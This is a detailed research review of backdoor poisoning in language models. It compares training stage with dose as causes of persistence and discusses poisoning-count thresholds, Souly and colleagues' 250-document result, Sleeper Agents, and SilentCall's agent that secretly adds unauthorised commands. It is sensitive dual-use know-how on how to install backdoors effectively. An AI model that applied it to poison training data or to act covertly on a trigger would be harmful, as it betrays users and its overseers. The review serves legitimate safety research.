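# Backdoor persistence in language models: training stage versus strength of the training signal

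## What backdoor persistence is and why timing and dose are hard to tell apart

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour, called the payload, that the model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) uses a harmless example in which a model writes ordinary English until an odd three-word phrase appears, then writes German. Someone who never typed the phrase would have no reason to think the model unusual.

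A model learns such a behaviour from poisoned examples, which are training documents or samples that teach the link between trigger and payload. In the German case, a poisoned example is an English text that contains the phrase, followed by a passage in German. Clean training uses data with no poisoned examples. Security researchers study backdoors because much training text comes from the public web, where outsiders can plant documents. Safety researchers also plant backdoors on purpose, as stand-ins for unwanted tendencies that a model might acquire without anyone intending it.

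The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test prompts on which the model shows the payload. Studies differ in how many attempts they allow per prompt, which can change the ASR a lot. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts shows the payload, and they also report the single-attempt rate. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of showing the payload, the single-attempt rate is 5%, but the 32-attempt rate is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%.

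Some backdoors survive later training better than others. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes planted backdoors that standard safety training failed to remove, while Souly and colleagues used a short course of corrective training to bring the rate at which a backdoor made one model switch to German back to almost 0%. Such differences might come from when the model learned the backdoor or from how strongly the training data taught it.

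### The stages of training

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, through many small updates. For each update, the training program computes which way each weight should move to improve the model's performance on a batch of data, then moves it slightly in that direction. The learning rate sets the size of that step.

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on instructions paired with good responses. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and shifts the model towards the better one; a common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, and training makes high-scoring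 ones, such as correct answers to a maths problem, more likely. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) groups preference training and RL as "alignment". Everything after pretraining is called post-training, and it turns a text predictor into an assistant or agent.

Few developers publish the settings for every stage, but the Allen Institute for AI and the chipmaker AMD do. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 models in full, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) does the same for an AMD model with 16 billion weights. The Olmo figures below are for the 7-billion-weight version that reasons before it answers.

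| Stage | Olmo 3: data | Olmo 3: peak learning rate | Instella-MoE: data | Instella-MoE: peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.1 trillion tokens | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Further pretraining on selected and long documents | 150 billion tokens | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | about 314 billion tokens | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.4 billion tokens | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | about 2.9 million examples | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
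| Preference training (DPO) | 150,000 pairs | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 150,000 pairs | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Reinforcement learning | about 105,000 prompts | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 29,800 prompts | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The batch sizes reported by Ettinger and colleagues imply about 1.4 million updates in the main pretraining run and fewer than 1,200 in DPO. The peak learning rate falls by a factor of nearly 4,000 between the two stages. Learning rates are not strictly comparable across stages, because each stage optimises a different objective, but the gap is large enough that a poisoned document in the pretraining data and a poisoned pair in the preference data would update the model in steps of very different sizes.

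The stage names also don't stand for fixed amounts of training. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) fine-tunes at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, a twentieth of Instella's. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) runs one form of DPO at 5 × 10⁻⁶, about 60 times the rate in the table. The order of stages varies too. *K2-Horizon* (2026) puts supervised fine-tuning after RL, and its largest model saw about 330 billion tokens in that fine-tuning. "The backdoor survived fine-tuning" can therefore mean that it survived a little further training or a great deal.

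### Installation and persistence

A backdoor is installed if it works at the end of the training that contained the poison, and its persistence is how much of it remains after further clean training or training meant to remove it.

Suppose two hypothetical backdoors, A and B, both have an ASR of 98% when poisoning ends. During the clean training that follows, A loses 5% of its remaining ASR every 1,000 updates, and B loses 40%. After 1,000 updates, A is at 93% and B at 59%. After 5,000, A is at 76% and B at 8%. Testing only at the end of poisoning would not reveal this difference. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (2026), which covers models trained jointly by many parties, describes fading this way, with a decay factor per clean step and a "lifespan", the number of clean steps before ASR drops below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 50%, A's lifespan is about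 13,000 updates and B's is about 1,300.

ASR can hide such a difference because it can't exceed 100%. A model that switches to German with probability 99% after the trigger and one that switches with probability 99.999% will have nearly the same ASR on a few hundred test prompts. Their log-odds (the natural logarithm of the probability of switching divided by the probability of not switching) are 4.6 and 11.5, so clean training has to lower the second model's log-odds two and a half times as far to bring its probability of switching down to 50%. More poison can keep strengthening a backdoor long after ASR has stopped rising.

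Real backdoors behave like A and B, though less neatly. Souly and colleagues installed the German switch in three ways that differed in how the poison was mixed with clean data. They trained each time until ASR was close to 100%, then continued with clean pretraining. The backdoor faded differently in each case. In one case ASR fell faster at first than in another but was higher after 3,000 steps, so persistence is hard to describe with a single number. Because they had only three cases, they declined to say which feature of the mixing was responsible.

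Measured persistence also depends on when the attack success rate (ASR) is first measured. Hu and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data and found a low ASR at the end of pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. The backdoor appeared after clean fine-tuning taught the model that format. Simply dividing the ASR after fine-tuning by the ASR before it would give a persistence far above 100%, as though clean training had strengthened the backdoor.

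### Ways to measure dose

Dose is shorthand for the total strength of the training signal. It depends on the number of poisoned examples (count), their percentage of the training data by examples or by tokens (share), the fraction of a training batch that is poisoned (per-batch density), the number of updates that involve poison, and the learning rate at those updates. Dose has no unit, and one of these quantities can rise while another falls. The variety of wordings and contexts in the poisoned examples may also add to the signal.

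A toy calculation shows how much the measures of dose can differ. In a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, 200 poisoned examples make up 2% of the data. In a pretraining collection of 100 million documents, 200 make up 0.0002%, a share ten thousand times smaller. If both runs use batches of 1,000 and pass through the data once, the fine-tuning run has ten batches with about 20 poisoned examples in each, so ten updates involve poison. The pretraining run has 100,000 batches, and about 200 of them contain a single poisoned document, so about 200 updates involve poison. The fine-tuning poison is far stronger by share and density but twenty times weaker by number of updates, and the two are equal by count.

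Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to install a backdoor in models whose training data differed more than twentyfold in size. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so installation depended on their number rather than their share of the data. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that operate software tools, also found that the count determined whether a backdoor installed, but not how strong it was once installed. Installation results may therefore be a poor guide to persistence, because a durable backdoor may require a different number of examples.

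### Two hypotheses

The timing hypothesis holds that persistence depends mainly on the stage at which the model learned the backdoor. Early learning might last longer because pretraining largely forms the model and later stages build on the result. Alternatively, late learning might last longer because it happens in the format in which the model will later operate and because less training follows to disturb it. In either case, moving the poison to another stage at the same dose should change persistence, while raising the dose within a stage should have little effect, provided the original dose was enough to install the backdoor.

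Under the strength hypothesis, training stage affects persistence only because different stages tend to come with different doses. A backdoor learned from many updates at a high learning rate should outlast one learned from a few weak updates, regardless of when in training each was learned. Increasing the dose within a stage should make the backdoor more persistent, but moving the same dose to another stage should hardly change its persistence.

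Timing and dose could both matter, and they could also interact. For example, dose might matter a great deal in fine-tuning and very little in pretraining.

### Why the obvious comparison fails

Researchers usually plant backdoors late in training and in concentrated form. They take a model that has finished pretraining, often one that is already an assistant, and fine-tune it on a small dataset with a large share of poisoned examples, nearly half in some of the *SilentCall* runs. What a model learns in pretraining comes early and from a small share of the data, whether the source is a stray poisoned document or the ordinary text about AI to which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) traces general tendencies. A poisoned share of 0.00016% was enough for the largest model of Souly and colleagues, which is roughly 300,000 times smaller than the share in those *SilentCall* runs.

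Suppose a planted backdoor survives safety training and something learned in pretraining does not. The two differ in both training stage and concentration, so we cannot tell from the comparison which difference was responsible. Souly and colleagues see a version of this problem in earlier work. They describe its findings on whether backdoors survive post-training as inconclusive, and they point out that the well-known persistent backdoors in the *Sleeper Agents* work were not introduced during pretraining.

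Poison can be a small fraction of the training data and still be a strong signal. Hu and colleagues poisoned at most 0.1% of their pretraining data, but 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens of poison, about 240 times as much as in the 250 documents. Because a pretraining experiment can deliver this much poison even when it is early and dilute, interpreting whether the backdoor survives requires considering the total number of poisoned tokens.

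A two-by-two design, with early and late poison each at a weak and a strong dose, separates the effects of timing and dose. The hypothetical figures below show why all four combinations are necessary. Each figure is the percentage of a backdoor's initial ASR that remains after clean training, and each row is a different possible scenario.

| If persistence depends on… | Early, weak | Early, strong | Late, weak | Late, strong |
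|---|---|---|---|---|
| timing only (late lasts longer) | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| strength only | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| both, equally | 20 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| strength, but only when the poison is late | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

The outer columns, weak early poison and strong late poison, are identical in every row. The usual comparison covers only these two conditions, so it cannot tell any of these worlds apart. Only the middle columns, strong early poison and weak late poison, can distinguish them.

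In those cells, the weak dose has to be strong enough to install the backdoor, since otherwise there is no persistence to measure. Experimenters have to choose which measure of dose to hold fixed, because equalising the count usually leaves the share and the number of updates unequal. They also have to keep the learning rate the same across stages, as Souly and colleagues did in one experiment that poisoned the same model at three points in its pretraining. The wording of the poison should match too, since pretraining data consists mostly of documents and fine-tuning data of conversations.

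The clean training that follows the poison is the hardest thing to equalise. In a normal pipeline, early poison is followed by the rest of pretraining and all of post-training, while poison in the preference data is followed only by RL. If timing means the state of the model when it is trained on the poison, both backdoors need the same clean training afterwards, with the same data, number of updates and learning rate. If timing means position in a real pipeline, the unequal clean training is part of timing, and an early backdoor that fades may have done so only because it went through more of it. Both kinds of experiment can be sound, but they answer different questions.

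Most experiments test only some combinations of stage and dose. An experiment that varies the dose within a single stage can show that strength matters there, but not whether timing matters. One that moves a fixed dose between stages tests timing only at that dose, and a null result at a very high dose may just mean that every backdoor was too strong for clean training to weaken.

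## Experiments that vary the number and share of poisoned examples

To test timing and dose in a two-by-two design, experimenters need a weak dose and a strong one, so they first have to know which measure of dose matters. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that fix the training stage, vary the number of poisoned examples or the amount of clean data, and test whether the backdoor works when training ends.

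Researchers used to describe pretraining poison as a share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. Few attackers could plant that many, and the number would grow with each larger model, but Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents.

### Models trained from scratch

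The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found close to optimal for a given computing budget. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They used three random seeds per setting, for a total of 72 models.

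Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. The payload was gibberish because researchers can check for it at any point in pretraining, whereas they can only test whether a trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests once the model has learned to refuse them.

To measure gibberish, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, which reflects how hard a text is to predict. For a text of T tokens it is exp(−(1/T) Σ ln pₜ), where pₜ is the probability a language model assigns to token t given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a random draw from 20 equally likely tokens. Fluent text scores low and random tokens score very high. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and calculated how much the trigger raised perplexity. An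 increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

With 100 poisoned documents, the backdoor did not install. With 250, it installed at every model size and amount of data, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The table shows the share of poisoned data in each run, calculated from an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned tokens per million, 100 documents (failed) | Poisoned tokens per million, 250 documents (installed) |
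|---|---|---|---|
| 600M, half data | 6 billion | 28 | 70 |
| 600M | 12 billion | 14 | 35 |
| 600M, double data | 24 billion | 7 | 18 |
| 2B, half data | 20 billion | 8.4 | 21 |
| 2B | 40 billion | 4.2 | 11 |
| 2B, double data | 80 billion | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| 7B | 140 billion | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.65 | 1.6 |

Each figure in the last column is 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens divided by the size of the training data. Share did not decide the outcome, since 100 documents failed in the smallest dataset (28 poisoned tokens per million) at a share 17 times higher than that of the 250 documents that worked in the largest (1.6 per million).

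The result is best described as "near-constant" because Souly and colleagues tried only three counts. The final outcomes show only that each model's threshold lies between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, so it could vary by a factor of up to 2.5 between models. That still rules out proportional growth, which would have made the 13B model need about 22 times as many documents as the 600M one. The learning curves give finer evidence. With 500 poisoned documents in the training data, models of every size began producing gibberish after training on a similar number of them.

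Model size and clean data mostly grew together in this design. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, so their faster learning might be cancelling out the dilution. The runs with half and double data address this, since they vary clean data fourfold at a fixed model size and success barely changes. But fourfold is much less than 22-fold, and these runs were done only on the two smaller models. Souly and colleagues think larger models may be somewhat easier to poison.

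### Fine-tuning on more and more clean data

Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples, trained for one pass through the data, and repeated each setting five times. ASR rose with the number of poisoned samples, and the curve was nearly the same at each dataset size.

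They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service, using the switch to German as the payload. ASR passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 question-and-answer pairs. The poisoned share needed fell from at least 5% in the smallest dataset to less than 0.1% in the largest. The evidence is weakest at 100,000 pairs, where cost limited most settings to a single run.

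In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) paired a trigger with a one-word reply of agreement. Across datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 samples and Llama models of 1 and 8 billion weights, they found a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples, past which nearly every triggered reply contained that word. The Llama models often went on to comply with a harmful request, while GPT-3.5 usually stopped after the single word. Whether 50 examples were enough to backdoor GPT-3.5 therefore depends on whether the payload is the word of agreement or compliance with the request.

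### What the fitted curves add

Souly and colleagues also looked for formulas that predict ASR from the number of poisoned samples (β) and the total number of samples (n). They used symbolic regression, a search through formulas built from a few basic operations, and kept the simplest one that fitted closely. For GPT-3.5-turbo they obtained

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

With no poison, the exponent is 1 and ASR is 2/n, which is almost zero. Each poisoned sample shrinks the exponent by a tenth, and as it approaches zero ASR approaches 100%. Taking logarithms twice gives the number of samples needed for a chosen ASR:

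β = ln[ ln(n/2) / ln(1/ASR) ] / ln(1/0.9)

In this formula, n is inside two logarithms, so Souly and colleagues describe the required number of poisoned examples as growing roughly like log log n. Increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 samples raises ln(n/2) from 6.2 to 10.8, but raises the required number by only about five. The Llama formula has the same form.

For pretraining, the search produced ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β), which does not depend on n. This formula comes from runs that resumed the pretraining of an existing open model, Pythia-6.9B, not from the 72 models trained from scratch. It gives an ASR of 80% at a β of about 3, which makes sense only if β counts poisoned batches of 1,024 text sequences rather than single documents. So it shouldn't be read as a second measurement of the 250-document threshold.

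The formulas are best treated as summaries of the trend's general shape. Souly and colleagues warn that many functions fit equally well over the range they tested, and that adding data points or allowing other operations could change the result. The printed GPT-3.5 formula puts the 80% mark at 32 to 37 samples, well below the 50 to 90 they measured, perhaps because the constants were rounded. It predicts a difference of five samples between the smallest and largest datasets, but the counts they tested near the threshold were ten apart. Their data therefore can't really distinguish log log growth from no growth, though either is very far from requiring a fixed share of the dataset.

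### What a constant count leaves out

The number of poisoned samples needed to install a backdoor stays roughly constant only while other parts of the dose stay constant too. Learning rate is the clearest example. OpenAI's service lets customers set the learning rate as a multiple of a default. Souly and colleagues found that, with 1,000 samples in total, lowering this multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned samples needed for an 80% attack success rate from 20 to 90. Llama also needed more poisoned samples at lower learning rates.

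So the number of poisoned samples and the learning rate can partly substitute for each other, but not proportionally. If dose were the count times the learning rate, cutting the rate sixteenfold would have required 320 samples instead of 90.

The learning rate when the model sees the poison also matters. When Souly and colleagues lowered the rate steadily during the Llama fine-tuning, evenly mixed poison worked about as well as before, but poison placed at the very end mostly failed, which they attributed to the tiny updates at that point. Because learning rates differ so much between pretraining and preference training, 250 poisoned examples do not provide the same training signal in both stages.

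Souly and colleagues resumed Pythia's pretraining from the halfway point and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. They found that attack success rate (ASR) followed the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. They then varied the density of poisoned samples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such batches occurred. At a given density, the frequency of poisoned batches made little difference to the number of poisoned samples needed to reach a particular ASR. At higher densities, the model needed more poisoned samples, though slightly fewer updates.

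Their tentative explanation is that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. Each update averages over the whole batch, so 500 similar examples in one batch still produce one step, and the model doesn't learn five times as much as it would from 100. Suppose a backdoor takes ten poisoned updates when 10% of each batch is poisoned and eight when 50% is. With batches of 1,024, that is about 1,000 poisoned samples at 10% and 4,100 at 50%.

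If this is right, "a constant number of examples" may mean "a constant number of poisoned updates". In the from-scratch runs, the 250 poisoned documents were spread through billions of tokens, so most were probably the only poisoned document in their batch. The German-switch runs on GPT-3.5 used a batch size of one, so every poisoned sample produced its own update. Neither experiment separates the effect of the number of examples from that of the number of updates. The distinction matters little to an attacker planting a few web pages, but a researcher needs it to match the dose between a sparse pretraining run and a dense fine-tuning run.

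### A payload that needs more poison

*SilentCall* tests a more complicated payload in an agent that carries out software tasks by issuing commands. When the trigger is present, the agent adds an unauthorised command to the legitimate one and does not tell the user. Researchers at Armada fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-4B (4 billion weights) 161 times, each time with 25 to 3,181 poisoned conversations and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if ASR reached 90%.

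It never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations, even when nearly half the data was poison, and it did so regularly only from about 1,000. The researchers also grouped the runs by poisoned share:

| Poisoned share of the data | Runs that installed the backdoor |
|---|---|
| 0–15% | 0 of 18 |
| 15–25% | 2 of 29 |
| 25–35% | 22 of 48 |
| 35–45% | 6 of 17 |
| 45–55% | 12 of 25 |
| 55–65% | 17 of 20 |
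| 65–100% | 4 of 4 |

The dip at 35–45% is weak evidence for the claim that share does not decide installation, because the difference between 6 of 17 and 22 of 48 could easily be chance, and the success rate otherwise rises with share. The floor of 750 poisoned examples is more persuasive, since a high share did not make up for a low count.

The sweep can't show that a high count of poisoned examples works at a very low share, because with at most 3,181 clean conversations, 750 poisoned ones always made up at least 19% of the data. The evidence for that has to come from Souly and colleagues' results at shares below 0.1%. The Armada researchers also gave every run two passes through its data, so runs with more conversations made more updates. It is therefore unclear how much of the threshold depends on the number of examples and how much on the number of updates.

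Near the threshold, results depend heavily on the random seed. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean conversations, differing only in their seed, ended with ASRs of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%, although their final training losses were almost identical. At that count, more poison seems to make the backdoor more likely but not certain. Four seeds are too few to estimate the chance, since if two of four runs succeed, the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 93%.

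The balance between poisoned and clean data did affect whether the behaviour stayed tied to its trigger. Of the 36 installed models trained on at least as many clean conversations as poisoned ones, 31 issued the unauthorised command on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. Of the 27 trained on more poisoned conversations than clean ones, only 7 did. A model that misbehaves regardless of the trigger doesn't have a backdoor in the strict sense. In this experiment, the number of poisoned examples determined whether a model learned the payload, but learning to produce it only with the trigger depended on the balance of the data.

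It is unclear why the threshold is so much higher than the 50 to 90 samples for GPT-3.5. The payload is more elaborate, the trigger is an ordinary detail of the context instead of a strange phrase, the model is smaller, and the criterion for success is stricter. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. The number of poisoned examples needed may stay constant as clean data grows, but it varies from one behaviour to another.

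### Poison that works only when diluted

In the sweeps so far, clean data hardly affected whether the model learned the payload. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, describe cases where poisoned examples have little or no effect until someone adds clean ones. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B, the teacher, to answer only in German, and had it write lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing a particular user name. The lists contained no German. They then trained another copy, the student, on 5,000 of these lists, and it still answered in English. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the student answered in German on 72% of prompts with that name and on none of the prompts without it. This is an example of subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through apparently unrelated data, which depends on the teacher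 and student starting from the same model.

The extra updates that come with more data don't seem to explain the effect. When Clarke and colleagues trained a student on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, for as many updates as they used with the largest mixture, it never answered in German. Students trained only on poisoned lists, 100,000 of them, answered in German at most 4% of the time.

The effect also appears without subliminal learning. After training on 600 examples of archaic bird names paired with the trigger, Qwen3-8B adopted a nineteenth-century persona in about 8% of its replies to triggered prompts. Adding 20,000 examples of bird names still in use raised this to 72%, although a manual check suggested that the automated judge overcounted such replies. In a small handwritten-digit classifier, adding correctly labelled digits without the trigger raised a backdoor's success rate from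 10% to 61% on digits that were never poisoned, with the same number of updates in every run.

The clean examples have to resemble the poisoned ones. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the rate of German replies was 0%.

They explain this with a small regression model. Suppose that a poisoned example has two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name), and shows a trait of size θ. The student has to divide θ into a part due to the task, b_task, and a part due to the trigger, b_trig. Apart from random noise, training on n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples minimises

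n_p(θ − b_task − b_trig)² + (a + q·n_c)·b_task² + c·b_trig²

The first term penalises a poor fit to the poisoned examples. The number q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned task. Clean examples contain the task but not the trait, so they push b_task towards zero. The constants a and c represent the student's resistance to changing its behaviour. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c because the task is a far more prominent feature than a name, so a small change in how the student treats the task can have a large effect.

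At the minimum, (a + q·n_c)·b_task = c·b_trig. With the values that they chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, poison alone makes b_task 30 times as large as b_trig. The student links German to number lists, and since the test questions are ordinary conversation with no number lists, nobody sees any German. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples reverses the balance, making b_trig 67 times as large as b_task. The share of the trait that ends up attached to the trigger is

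L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

| Poisoned examples | Closely matched clean examples (q = 1) | L |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.69 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.06 |

This helps reconcile the result with a constant count of poisoned examples. Once there are plenty of matched clean examples, adding more barely changes L, and the number of poisoned examples determines the outcome. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning datasets always included clean examples similar to the poisoned ones, so their experiments may have started in that range. In their pretraining runs, each poisoned document began with ordinary text, which may have provided a similar contrast.

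The regression model predicts that no amount of poison should work without clean examples, but Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model from Google, learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone. The regression also leaves out batch size, which affected the results. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B never learned the backdoor when batches were small enough to contain well under one poisoned list on average, even though smaller batches meant more updates. Larger batches sometimes worked. Souly and colleagues had found that poisoned examples were less effective when crowded into a batch, whereas here they had no effect when spread too thinly. The two settings differ in so many ways that neither finding gives a general rule for density.

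Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models and did not test pretraining. They fine-tuned nearly all of their language models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Still, the results show that the number of poisoned examples does not determine the dose by itself, because the same examples can teach a backdoor in one dataset and almost nothing in another.

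### From installation to persistence

These thresholds apply to the model during or at the end of training on the poisoned data. Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

Their from-scratch runs offer some indirect evidence about persistence. With 250 poisoned documents spread over 260 billion tokens, about a billion tokens of clean text separated one poisoned document from the next, compared with about 48 million for the 600M model. For the backdoor to build up, a model had to retain some of what it learned from each document until the next one arrived, and a gap some 20 times longer did not noticeably weaken the result. This makes very fast forgetting unlikely, although the larger models may have learned more from each document. The evidence applies only to pretraining on ordinary text, since post-training uses different data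 and objectives.

A model can lose a backdoor during the training that installed it. When Clarke and colleagues trained all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA, all nine students learned to answer in German. Six then lost the behaviour completely between the seventh and sixteenth pass through the data, even though it still contained the poisoned lists. None of nine LoRA students lost the behaviour, but the two sets used different learning rates, so the training method may not be the cause.

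A sweep that measured persistence would include more poisoned examples than are needed to install the backdoor, then put every model through the same clean training. Souly and colleagues did not give their 250-document and 500-document models this clean training. Both groups reliably produced gibberish at the end of pretraining, but it is unknown whether the extra 250 documents would have made the backdoor last longer.

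## Experiments that move the poison earlier or later in training

Researchers who varied the number of poisoned examples mostly spread them evenly through the data, so their results don't show whether it matters when a model sees the poison. Testing that requires giving the same model the same poison at different points in training. Souly and colleagues did this in pretraining by restarting an open model from saved checkpoints, and in fine-tuning by reordering the data.

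### Three points in one pretraining run

The Pythia family of open models includes saved copies of each model (checkpoints) from throughout pretraining, along with the code and the internal state of the optimiser, the program that computes each weight update. Other researchers can therefore resume the original run from a chosen step almost exactly. Souly and colleagues took the model with 6.9 billion weights at steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 steps. Each step covers 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, so the three copies had already seen about 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens of clean text. Each copy then trained on ten batches made up entirely of poisoned examples teaching the switch to German. The researchers ran the experiment with three random seeds.

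All three copies reached a high ASR after about four batches. Seeing four times as much clean text beforehand made no visible difference to how quickly the model learned the backdoor.

In the main version of the experiment, every copy trained on the poison at the same learning rate, the one Pythia's schedule prescribes at step 142,000, which was the lowest of the three. The schedule lowers the rate as pretraining goes on, so under the original settings the same poisoned batch would move the weights further at step 35,000 than at step 142,000. If the early copy had then learned faster, the cause could have been either greater receptiveness in a younger model or the larger steps. Larger steps could also have hidden lower receptiveness in a younger model.

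The researchers then repeated the runs with each checkpoint's scheduled learning rate. ASR again became high after roughly the same number of poisoned batches, although the results at step 35,000 were noisier. The similarity is a little surprising, since learning rate strongly affected how much poison GPT-3.5 needed in fine-tuning. The large amount of poison may explain it. Four batches contain 4,096 poisoned examples, enough to raise ASR from almost nothing to near its ceiling within a handful of updates. Measuring progress in whole batches would miss a difference of about 20% in the amount of poison needed.

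Timing did seem to affect how precisely the backdoor responded to its trigger. Souly and colleagues also tested the models with a phrase that resembled the trigger. Right after poisoning, the models sometimes switched to German for this phrase too, but clean pretraining from step 142,000 quickly corrected most of these errors. An early backdoor is followed by more clean training, so it may end up more precise than one learned in the last few steps, and a tester would be less likely to activate it by accident.

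### Decay under clean pretraining

The checkpoint comparison measured ASR while the model was still training on poison. To study persistence, Souly and colleagues followed the poisoned training with clean training for two of the three checkpoints. Starting from step 142,000, they trained on five poisoned batches and then 995 clean ones, which took the model to the end of its original schedule. ASR fell slowly, along a curve they describe as approximately logarithmic.

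In a logarithmic decline, ASR falls by the same number of percentage points with every tenfold increase in the number of clean steps. Suppose ASR is 100% after one clean step and 80% after 1,000. On a logarithmic curve, it would still be about 67% after 100,000 steps. If ASR instead fell by 20% of its current value every 1,000 steps, it would be practically zero by then, since 0.8¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The shape of the curve therefore makes a large difference to how much of a backdoor survives when the poison arrives early in pretraining, with 100,000 or more clean steps to come.

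A run of 995 clean steps can't show which shape the decay follows over a hundred times as many steps. Those clean steps also came when the learning rate was lowest, so each one changed the weights least. Poison at step 35,000 would be followed by another 108,000 clean updates, nearly all at higher learning rates. Souly and colleagues conclude that even five poisoned batches in 143,000 can leave a somewhat successful backdoor. That is fair for poison near the end of pretraining, but the run is much weaker evidence about poison near the beginning.

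The other decay runs started from step 71,000, with poison mixed into clean batches. They produced the three German-switch backdoors whose decay curves crossed, and which Souly and colleagues declined to rank. The rule for when to stop poisoning complicates the comparison. The researchers began clean training once ASR had levelled off near 100%, and denser poisoned batches need more poisoned examples to reach that level, so the three models had probably received different amounts of poison. Their backdoors may also have differed greatly in strength in ways that ASR can't measure once it is near 100%.

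The difference between the decay from step 71,000 and the decay from step 142,000 cannot be attributed to timing, because the two sets of runs also differed in how densely the poison was packed, how long the clean training lasted, and probably the learning rate. No model was poisoned at step 35,000 and then followed through clean training. In the Pythia runs, the point in pretraining therefore had little effect on installation at a strong dose, but whether it affects persistence remains an open question.

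### The order of data within fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues were able to do many more runs in fine-tuning. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests. Each dataset contained poisoned examples, an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, which the model should refuse, and ordinary instructions. They either shuffled everything together or put all the harmful requests, with and without the trigger, at the start or end of the dataset.

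Shuffled poison worked best, but the comparison doesn't hold the number of poisoned updates fixed. With 10,000 samples and a batch size of 32, a run has about 313 updates. If 100 poisoned examples fall at random, about 86 of those updates include at least one. At the start or end, the same 100 examples and their 100 paired refusals fill only six or seven updates. Shuffling may have worked better because it produced about a dozen times as many poisoned updates, and when the poison appeared may have mattered little.

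The comparison between start and end is cleaner because the number of poisoned updates is the same, but the paper's descriptions of the results seem to conflict. According to the text, poison at the end was very effective with 100 or more poisoned samples and ineffective with fewer, while 20 samples were enough at the start. The captions of two figures, however, describe poison at the start as mostly ineffective. Both could be true if early poison leaves a modest ASR at most counts, while late poison has no effect at 20 samples and a large effect at 100. Souly and colleagues tested these two arrangements at fewer counts than the shuffled one, so there is little evidence for a crossover, and the figure of 20 isn't very reliable.

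Another observation by Souly and colleagues supports this. When the Llama model had trained on fewer ordinary instructions before the poison arrived, in datasets of 1,000 samples instead of 10,000, it needed fewer poisoned samples at the end, so earlier clean fine-tuning seemed to make the backdoor harder to learn. They say they have no good explanation, but suggest that the clean training had moved the weights to a place from which the behaviour was harder to reach. The Pythia copies showed no such effect after far more clean training. One possible reason is that clean pretraining gave Pythia more of what it was already learning, whereas the instructions were a new kind of data for the Llama model, but nobody has tested this.

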